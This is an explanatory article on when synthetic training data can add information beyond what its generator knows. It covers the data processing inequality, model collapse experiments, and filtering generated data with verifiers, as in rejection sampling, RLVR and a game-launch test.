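# When synthetic training data adds information beyond what its generator already knows

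## What it means for generated data to add information

Synthetic data is training data that comes from an automated process, usually a language model, rather than directly from people. The term covers invented exercises, worked solutions and rewritten documents. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses the term more broadly to include preferences, scores and any output that a program keeps because it passed a test. The model that writes the data is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. They can be the same model, as when a developer has a model write a million solutions and then trains that model on them.

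Synthetic data is now routinely used to train language models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that includes synthetic text from stronger open models and from the developer's own. Some models train only on synthetic data. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities had models write almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, starting from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A small model trained only on this text beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and one on educational documents from the web. Even after those two had received extra training in answering questions, it led them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

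A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, appears to rule this out. It states that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source, and a model that writes text is processing what it took from its own training data. The machine-learning blogger dblalock, who framed the puzzle this way, gives two easy answers that explain part of it. When a strong model writes for a weak one, the weak model receives information the strong one already had, so no new information is needed. Larger models wrote the text in the Wikipedia experiment, so this may explain much of that result. Small gains can also come from regularization, which makes a learner less sensitive to accidents in its data. For example, adding noisy copies of the data to an ordinary linear regression can improve its predictions, though the copies contain no new information. Neither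 answer does much to explain large improvements in a model trained on its own outputs.

### How models write and how researchers score them

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next in existing text gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples after the main training run. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a student model trained on synthetic data can at best become an exact copy of its predecessor if its only goal is to match the predecessor's outputs.

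The model generates text by drawing a token from its probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The sampling temperature controls how random each draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature near 0 yields the top token almost every time, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely. At any positive temperature, a thousand runs on one question can produce many different answers.

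Something then has to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output. It may be a proof checker, a set of unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare the results with the expected ones) or another model acting as a judge. With a reliable verifier, researchers can measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the measure to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so the usual method is to draw a larger number N, count the C correct ones and compute

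pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

which is the chance that a random k of the N attempts include a correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

### Three senses of "knows"

Whether generated data can go beyond what its generator knows depends on what "knows" means. Some of the confusion about synthetic data comes from mixing three meanings of the word.

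The widest definition of a generator's knowledge includes everything that could be derived from its weights with unlimited computation. By this definition, a model that has memorized the 600-digit product of two primes also contains both primes, though factoring the product could take impractically long.

A narrower meaning is what the generator can get right at least once in many attempts, which pass@k measures. The number of attempts has to be practical, because, as *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) observes, a model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability would eventually solve every problem. A practical number of attempts can still solve many more problems than one attempt does. In the paper's experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 coding model, resolved 15.9% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 56% within 250.

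Reach can also make a model look more capable than it is. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a sample of math problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts, but an attempt counted as correct if only its final answer matched. On programming-contest problems, where a program has to pass a series of tests, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. Lucky guesses at short numerical answers probably also explain part of the difference.

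The narrowest meaning is what the generator gives as its first answer. This is what most users see and what most benchmarks report.

These three can differ widely. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. When the models always chose the most probable token, their answers were right 21.2% of the time. For 44.3% of the questions, at least one of 1,000 samples was right. To test what the weights encode, the researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 put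 76% of its probability on BMW, which makes an engine called B58. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though that answer never appeared among the samples.

The classifier did use outside information, since it was trained on other questions with known answers. It learned from them how the model represents correctness in general, and the researchers made sure that they did not reveal the answers to the test questions. The result therefore seems good evidence that a model's weights can contain a fact in a form that can be read by a procedure that needs little compute, even when the fact is practically impossible to obtain by sampling.

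A student can improve without gaining new information. If training a generator on its own samples raised its first-answer score from 21% toward 44%, it would be more useful, but the model's weights would contain no new facts.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns the widest meaning, which is what the weights imply. Let X be the thing to learn, such as a fact or the rule that determines which answers are correct. X is treated as uncertain, and its entropy H(X) measures that uncertainty in bits. If X has n equally likely values, H(X) is log₂ n bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y) is the average further reduction from seeing Z when Y is already known.

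Suppose a procedure computes Z from Y, perhaps with the help of dice, and has no other access to X. Then X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, and the inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) gives at an introductory level and Li and colleagues repeat, takes two lines. The information that Y and Z carry jointly can be split in either order:

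I(X; Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Z depends on X only through Y, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero and I(X;Z) equals I(X;Y) minus I(X;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

Training on generated data makes the chain longer. The source X shapes a model Z, the model writes data D, and the next model Z_next trains on D:

X → Z → D → Z_next.

Applying the theorem along the chain gives I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X;Z). This holds even though sampling is random, because the randomness affects which answers appear in D but is independent of which of them is true.

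That chain omits a direct dependence found in most real pipelines. Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs starts from the generator's weights, so Z_next depends on Z directly as well as through D. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound for this case. Since D comes from Z and noise, the pair (Z, D) contains no more information about X than Z alone, and the same inequality follows. If a student starts from different weights, the limit is the information that generator and student contain together, which can exceed what either contains separately.

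Li and colleagues predict that a closed loop, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs with no outside signal, will collapse. The inequality alone does not imply this, because it allows a loop to preserve all its information. Losses come from finite samples and imperfect training, and they affect rare cases first. The inequality also does not cap test scores. Wang and colleagues ran 15 rounds of a loop called R-Zero, in which one model writes math questions, another answers them, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems rose until round 4 and was declining by round 9.

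Training can raise a model's score without adding any information about the truth. Suppose a model gives four candidate answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and these match how often each is right. Sampling at temperature 1 produces a correct answer 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If training makes the model always give its most probable answer, it will be correct 40% of the time.

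### What an outside signal can add

Successful pipelines usually do let something in. Call it S, an outside signal: anything that shapes the data and that the generator does not determine, such as a test suite, a source document or a human judgement. The next model now depends on Z and S together, and Li and colleagues extend the bound accordingly:

I(X;Z_next) ≤ I(X;Z,S) = I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z).

The last term is the room for improvement. It counts only the information about X that S carries and the model lacks, so even an excellent source contributes nothing if the model has already learned what it provides.

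For example, a fact with 16 equally likely values has 4 bits of uncertainty. If a model has narrowed these to 4 candidates and has no preference among them, it holds 2 bits of information about the fact, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. In a thousand samples from the model, each candidate appears about 250 times. A student can learn the list of four candidates from these samples, which is worth 2 bits, and it would learn no more from a million samples. Even 10 samples include the true value with a probability of 94%, but nothing in them shows which candidate is true.

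Brown and colleagues found the same situation on real problems. When they increased the number of samples per math question from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting an answer without knowing the correct one, using majority vote or a scoring model. Over the same increase in samples, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

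Now let someone check one of the four guesses against the truth. The result is "yes" with probability 1/4 and "no" with probability 3/4, and the information it brings is the entropy of that yes/no outcome:

−(1/4) log₂(1/4) − (3/4) log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

The blogger rjt1990, in *Feeding a Model on its Own Outputs*, values side information by how far it shifts the model's probabilities on average, which gives the same number. A "yes" identifies the answer and is worth 2 bits, while a "no" leaves three candidates and is worth log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average 0.81 bits. One check raises the expected accuracy of the model's first answer from 25% to 50%, and three checks are always enough to bring the model to the full 4 bits.

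How much information a check adds depends on the guess as well as the checker. Checking a blind guess among all 16 values would have added only 0.34 bits. In a game from University of Liège lecture slides, a submarine hides in one of 64 squares, and the first shot adds about 0.12 bits on average because it nearly always misses. Checking an answer in which a model already has well-founded 99% confidence adds 0.08 bits. A verifier therefore adds the most information when the generator is right some of the time.

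Errors in the checker greatly reduce the information it adds. If it returns the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random, the 0.81 bits shrink to about 0.41. If its verdict merely repeats the model's own preference, it adds zero bits, even if it looks independent.

### What the bound leaves out

Zenil and colleagues write that information conservation "sets a ceiling; it does not choose an empirical method". Its most important omissions for synthetic data are how much computation is needed and whether the student can use what the data contain.

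Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show why this is a problem, using the example of intercepted messages in code. On Shannon's measure, the encrypted text already contains the enemy's plans in full, because enough computation would break the code. Decrypting it therefore adds no information, even though nobody can act on the plans until they are decrypted. Xu and colleagues instead restrict the reader to a fixed family of prediction methods, V, and define usable information as the amount by which the data lowers the best prediction error achievable within V. On this measure, decryption raises the information from about zero to a large amount.

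They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, explaining that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but it doesn't limit what a real student model can gain.

The gap is widest in mathematics. A reader with the axioms and unlimited computation can derive every theorem, so a new proof gives that reader zero bits, as does a proof checker's verdict. Li and colleagues count proof checkers among their outside signals, which is surely right in practice, because real models cannot work out every consequence of the rules they have learned. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the whole puzzle about synthetic data to the assumption of a reader with unlimited computation. They propose epiplexity, a measure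 of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

The bound also leaves out how well the student learns and recalls facts. It counts a fact as present if the weights determine it, so the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found buried in their models would count in full, even though no user would ever have seen them. A student may also fail to learn a fact that its data plainly contain, because the fact appears too rarely or in a form that is hard to learn from. The Wikipedia experiment may partly reflect this, since the model trained directly on English Wikipedia did worse than one trained on questions and answers based on a selection of its articles.

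Data can carry information and still mislead a student. A checker that always returns the opposite of the true verdict carries the same 0.81 bits as an accurate one, because a reader who knows about the inversion could undo it. But a student that trains on whatever the checker accepts would learn falsehoods. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes repeated retraining with a verifier and finds that the model improves early on, then converges to what the verifier encodes. If the verifier is biased, the model moves away from the truth.

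### Routes by which generated data can help

Some methods raise the limit on what the student can learn by bringing in information it lacks. A generator stronger than the student does this, as does one that works from documents, which can hold facts that are in neither model's weights. An outside verifier adds information with each verdict, as in the 16-value example, where it discards some of the generator's outputs and the student trains on the rest. dblalock likens this to rejection sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing from one distribution by filtering draws from another. As in rejection sampling, the generator has to produce good outputs often enough for this to be practical, and the verifier has to recognize them.

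Other methods don't raise the ceiling, but they make knowledge in the weights easier to access, or make the model give accessible knowledge in its first answer. A model can judge its own outputs, which helps when it recognizes a right answer more reliably than it produces one. Gekhman and colleagues saw signs of this when they found that asking the models whether an answer was true ranked the candidates better than the probability of generating them did. Training on many unchecked outputs can average out errors that vary between outputs. Search uses computation to explore a game or a proof at length and records the results, so that the student can immediately give an answer that took the generator hours to find.

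Actual pipelines often combine computation with outside feedback. A system that searches for proofs and trains on the ones a proof checker accepts uses both, and a higher final score does not show how much each contributed.

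## Model collapse when nothing is added to the loop

Model collapse is the damage that can build up when models train on the outputs of earlier models. In the simplest case, a closed loop, the first model trains on real data and each later model trains only on its predecessor's outputs. In practice, each round tends to lose some information about the real data, and the loop has no source from which to recover it. The data processing inequality allows this loss but does not require it.

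*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces the losses mainly to sampling. Any dataset is finite, so it can miss rare cases. If a case has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the generator writes 10,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. Fitting errors add to the losses. A model may be unable to represent its data, as when a single bell curve has to describe data with two peaks, or training may miss the best fit the model could have reached.

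The next round starts from the damaged version. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, a case missing from one dataset has probability zero in every later round. A case expected to appear once per dataset has an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth round. The chance is 18% for a case expected to appear ten times and negligible for one expected to appear a hundred times. With enough rounds, only one case survives, and Shumailov and colleagues show that each case's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability.

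Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly. They give some probability to text they have never seen, so a case missing from the training data can reappear, though the data no longer determine how often. Fitting errors also do damage, even without sampling error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) isolates one such error in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and shows that it is enough to make the outputs drift further from the real data with each round.

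### A worked example with a bell curve

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution. Each round draws n samples from the current model and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the result is too small on average:

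E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

After t rounds with n samples each, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds. A value more than three original standard deviations from the mean initially has a 1-in-370 chance of being drawn. With 37% of the variance and an unchanged mean, that chance would fall to about 1 in 1.4 million. If each round used a million samples, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%.

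The 37% is an average, pulled up by a few runs in which the variance happened to grow. The median run keeps only about 13%. The mean also moves by a small random step each round, and in the long run these steps add up to a root-mean-square distance of one original standard deviation. Eventually the model gives nearly the same value every time, and that value is usually wrong.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The average variance stays constant only because a shrinking share of runs have enormous variance. This is a good reason to define collapse by what happens in a single run rather than by average error, as *A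 Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes.

The speed of collapse also matters. In the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider a simple model of collapse in which each model copies the frequencies in its data. The expected number of rounds until only one case remains is proportional to the number of samples per round. With a billion samples, it would be on the order of a billion rounds, so they conclude that total collapse in this setting "poses virtually no present threat". They add that rare cases disappear sooner. A case that should appear once in a billion samples is at risk from the first round.

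### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues' article made model collapse widely known. Their language experiments used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, small even then. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given each block of 64 tokens in that collection, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

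Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 on real Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real data. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, there was only minor degradation. The models that received original data also made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the comparison isn't entirely clean.

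In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Overall, later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, and genuine rare cases were lost. They also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced, which added false rare cases.

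Two details of the setup affect how much we can conclude from this result. The models generated their text by beam search, which kept only the five most probable continuations at each step, so the text had lost much of its variety before any model was trained on it. On the other hand, the prompts came from the original dataset, so real text still influenced what the models wrote about. Even the damaged models predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

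### Replacing real data or adding to it

The version without original data assumes that developers throw away their old dataset every time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round for every model when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

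Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps, which might explain the difference. To test this, the researchers grew the dataset at the same rate but filled it only with text from the latest model. Performance still degraded, though more slowly. Replacement also degraded performance faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, which supports the suspicion that beam search worsened the results in *Nature*.

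Linear regression shows why keeping the old data helps. Each round, the current model labels T inputs with d features each, adding random noise of variance σ² to every label, and the next model fits the result. The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Later errors are multiples of it:

| Training data in round n | Error relative to the first model | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic batch | n | 100 |
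| Only synthetic data from the latest model, but n times as much | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| The original data and every synthetic batch so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

With accumulation, the batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the training data. Its noise shifts the fitted model 1/i as much as it would alone, so it adds 1/i² as much squared error. Over all rounds, these contributions total at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error one batch would add alone. The middle row still grows without limit, but very slowly.

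Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but after 100 rounds the model is still worse than the first one, despite having trained on 100 times as much data. The results also varied by type of model. In image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces, error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

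### A small share of flawed data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They find that synthetic data can cause collapse even when it makes up 1% of the training set. Their main result also concerns linear regression, but it involves no loop. A single model trains once on a mixture, in which a fraction p of the examples come from a source that labels inputs by a slightly wrong rule. If c² is the average squared difference between the wrong labels and the right ones, then with n examples the test error is roughly

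σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers this floor, but only a weight of zero removes it.

The formula also suggests that a 1% share may matter little. Suppose σ² and c² both equal 1. With p = 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per parameter. With p = 50%, the floor is 0.25, which takes only four examples per parameter to reach. The theorem holds for any fixed share, but at small shares a developer would notice the floor only with a very large dataset, a very poor generator or both.

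Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on a collection of children's stories, used it to write imitations, and mixed these with the originals in varying proportions to train language models. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed the gains from additional training data. They expected improvement to eventually plateau or become very slow, which is weaker evidence than a measured plateau. When they trained only on imitations, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens but worse beyond about 30 billion, probably because the larger models fitted the generator's errors more closely.

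### What counts as collapse

Accumulation and strong collapse are compatible because the two results rest on different setups and different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the number of rounds grow, with generators whose random errors are centered on the truth, and define collapse as error that grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues let the dataset grow while one source keeps making the same mistakes, and define collapse as the point where more data stops helping. By the second definition, the accumulating regression in the table has also collapsed, since a hundredfold increase in data failed to lower its error. If generators become more accurate as developers collect more real data, c² shrinks and the floor falls with it.

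Schaeffer and colleagues object that researchers use "model collapse" for several different claims, and they seem to be right. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four: error that grows without limit, convergence on one or a few outputs, convergence on uniform randomness, and amplification of artifacts from earlier models. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the field still has no general definition. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse as degradation over time as developers use more and more synthetic data, which wouldn't cover a single round of training on a fixed mixture.

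Dohmatob and colleagues write in their introduction that even small quantities of synthetic data can lead a model to produce "gibberish", but their theorem shows only that prediction error has a floor, which can be tiny when there is little synthetic data. The gibberish in Shumailov and colleagues' examples came from models trained on generated text alone for several generations. No experiment described here shows a language model breaking down after training once on data that is 1% synthetic.

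### Models that train on one another's outputs

AI-generated text on the web comes from many models, so a future model will mostly encounter other models' outputs. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied this case in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* They gave two copies of a language model some shared data from books. One copy also received a private set of science questions, and the other a private set of grade-school math problems. In each later generation, both copies trained on a fixed-size mixture of their original data and text the two had just generated.

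The table shows the average prediction loss (lower is better) for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model before and after eight generations. The original data in these runs came equally from the shared and private sets.

| Share of generated text | Science model on science | Math model on math | Science model on math | Math model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 3.8 |
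| Half | 2.4 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 1.2 | 3.5 → 2.6 |
| All | 2.4 → 2.6 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 3.5 → 2.7 |

When half the training text was generated, each model improved a lot on the other's subject and lost almost nothing on its own. This fits the information bound, since each model's outputs are an outside signal for the other. The generated text began from prompts in the private datasets, so some of the information passed between the models may have come from real questions rather than model-written text. With no original data, each model got worse at its own subject but was still better at the other's than it had been at the start.

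The drawback was that the models became more alike. For a 1-billion-parameter version, Vu and colleagues measured the similarity of the two models' outputs on science prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Over 15 generations, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the training text was generated, and fell to 0.70 when none was. If many models train on one another's output for long enough, that output contains less and less that is new to them. Whether such a network degrades also depends on which models train on which others' output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that collapse spreads along paths from unstable models, and that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable.

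### How little real data is enough

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that a very small amount of real data prevents collapse. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, wrote that "even tiny amounts" might be enough, and *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026) described a single human example in an ocean of artificial data. The reports were based on *Lost in Retraining* (2025) by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. The study covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin.

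Jangjoo and colleagues prove that training these models by maximum likelihood in a closed loop always ends in collapse. They also prove that adding a single new real data point in every round can prevent collapse, however much generated data surrounds it.

Preventing collapse in this sense is also a modest achievement. Take a model of a coin that lands heads with probability q, and add m real tosses to a very large number of generated ones in each round. From the paper's formula for the long-run behavior, one can work out that the model's estimate of q keeps fluctuating forever, with a variance of

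q(1 − q)/(2m + 1).

That is the variance of an estimate from 2m + 1 real tosses alone. With one real toss per round, the model's estimate for a fair coin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its estimate for an event with a true probability of 1% would be below 0.1% nearly 90% of the time. To keep the second estimate typically within 0.1 percentage points of the true value, the loop would need about 5,000 real observations per round.

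Training with a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values, also prevents collapse in these models. But the same formula implies that, without real data, the long-run result depends only on the prior, so the model keeps its variety but loses all trace of the original data. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) mentions similar results for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the team still hopes to test larger networks. In *Lost in Retraining*, an account from his physics institute, Marsili told Foffano that the models differ from realistic neural networks.

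### How closely the experiments resemble actual training

Vu and colleagues looked at what developers have disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi model families. These disclosures suggest that developers reuse older datasets and add new ones, though companies have said much less about their data since 2023. Complete replacement is therefore a poor model of how developers build training sets from the web. It is closer to repeated self-training, as in the R-Zero loop, where accuracy peaked in round 4.

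Accumulation is closer to web training, but a dataset can't grow by a full batch every round forever, so Vu and colleagues draw a fixed-size sample from old and new data. Their data handling seems the most realistic of these experiments, but their training is less realistic because they fine-tune for 100 steps per generation on 12,500 examples. They also assume that all new data is synthetic, while new web text still includes human writing. Fresh human data should help considerably. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a small model of the kind used for images stays stable when 90% of each round's data is fresh, although it was tested on artificial clusters of points.

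Strong collapse addresses the question that developers of large models probably care about most, which is how much contaminated web text harms their models as their datasets grow. The answer depends on how large the generators' consistent errors are, and results from linear regression and a 124-million-parameter model can't establish that for current systems. The children's stories used as real data, both there and in the accumulation experiments, were themselves generated by larger language models, so "real" in those experiments only means that the data came from outside the loop.

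The largest language model in any of these experiments has 3 billion parameters. Most of the language results are averages over whole test sets, which barely change when a model loses a 1-in-10,000 case, so stable scores are weak evidence that rare knowledge has survived. In every experiment, the student trained on whatever the generator wrote, including its mistakes.

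## Filtering generated data with an outside check

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning puts a verifier between the generator and the student, so the student trains only on outputs that pass a check. One round has four steps:

1. The generator writes several answers to each question in a large set.
2. The verifier checks every answer, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a final number with the known result.
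3. The developer keeps the accepted answers, usually after removing duplicates and limiting how many come from one question.
4. A model trains on what is left, often together with the original data.

The new model can then serve as the generator for another round.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the generator answers question x with y, and let a(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts that answer and 0 if not. Li and colleagues give the distribution of accepted answers as

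π_acc(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · a(x,y).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by the acceptance rate for the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, split among three correct answers with probabilities of 12%, 6% and 2%. Perfect filtering removes the wrong answers and raises these probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%, which keeps their proportions the same.

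Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "filtered model" for the generator's distribution restricted to accepted answers. Of all the distributions that contain only accepted answers, it is the closest to the generator in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Its divergence from the generator follows from the definition and equals log₂(1/acceptance rate), which is 2.3 bits if 20% of the generator's answers pass and 5.6 bits if 2% do.

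Filtering multiplies the generator's probabilities by a(x,y), so it cannot produce an answer to which the generator gives zero probability. In practice, sampling also often misses rare correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, eight samples have a 15% chance of including a correct answer, and 32 samples have a 48% chance. Questions with no accepted answer drop out of the training set, so the remaining data favors what the generator already does well.

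### Learning from rejected answers

RLVR uses the same samples and checks, but it also trains on the failures. In a simple version, the model answers a question eight times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's weight in training. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get a weight of +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning in effect uses weights of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every RLVR weight is zero and the question has no effect on training.

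A yes/no reward doesn't determine how a model should divide its probability among right answers. Dymetman points out that a model that always gives the same right answer scores as well as the filtered model, which gives varied ones. Many developers add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If the student could represent any distribution, the best one would multiply the original model's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, a model that was right 20% of the time would become right 97% of the time. As β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the filtered model, so in theory RLVR with a very weak penalty has the same target as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

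Real models can't represent every distribution, so the weak penalty can favor a quite different one. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them right. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and splits probability among the right answers in the same proportions as the generator. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. With a small enough penalty, the second model scores higher. This may help explain why models often lose variety under RLVR, though Dymetman demonstrates the mechanism only on toy problems.

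### How a checker's errors get into the data

So far the verifier has been perfect. Suppose instead that it accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and that the generator is right with probability r. Filter precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is then

precision = t·r / (t·r + f·(1 − r)).

A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones looks fairly good. The first row of the table shows how it performs with two generators, and the other rows show the effect of improving it.

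| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision if 20% of outputs are right | Precision if 2% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 70% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 71% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 83% | 28% |
| 95% | 1% | 96% | 66% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 99% | 91% |

On the harder questions, five out of six accepted answers are wrong, because there are 49 wrong answers for every right one. That share would fall a lot if the check accepted fewer wrong answers, but would barely change if it accepted the 5% of right answers it now rejects. Taking more samples yields more accepted answers, but the same share of them are wrong.

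The formula also implies that precision can improve each round even if the checker stays the same. If training raises the share of correct outputs from 2% to 20%, the next training set will contain a much smaller share of wrong ones.

### A launch test for generated games

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much precision matters. They began with GameCraft-Bench, a set of 140 tasks in which a model must turn a one-paragraph description into a complete project for the game engine Godot. A judging model usually scores each game by looking at it as it runs. They found that replacing plain colored rectangles with real images multiplied a game's art score by 1.8, with no change to the code, and that randomly chosen images worked as well as suitable ones.

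The filter was therefore a launch test. A project passes if the engine starts it and exits normally, without errors reading scripts or loading files.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 111 reference projects from ten genres. In each round, the latest model wrote eight projects for each of the same 111 tasks. The researchers kept up to two working projects per task, added them to the reference projects and trained again from the original Qwen model. They tested the resulting model on 25 tasks from four genres that it had never trained on.

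| Model | New working projects for training | Test projects that launch | Test projects that launch and match the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference projects only | – | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Round 1 | 67 | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Round 2 | 123 | 30.9% | 12.4% |
| Round 3 | 186 | 42.2% | 14.4% |

The launch rate rose on all 25 tasks, and three repetitions with different random seeds ended at an average of 43.7%. The share of tasks with at least one working project in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 3.5% to 17.0% over three rounds.

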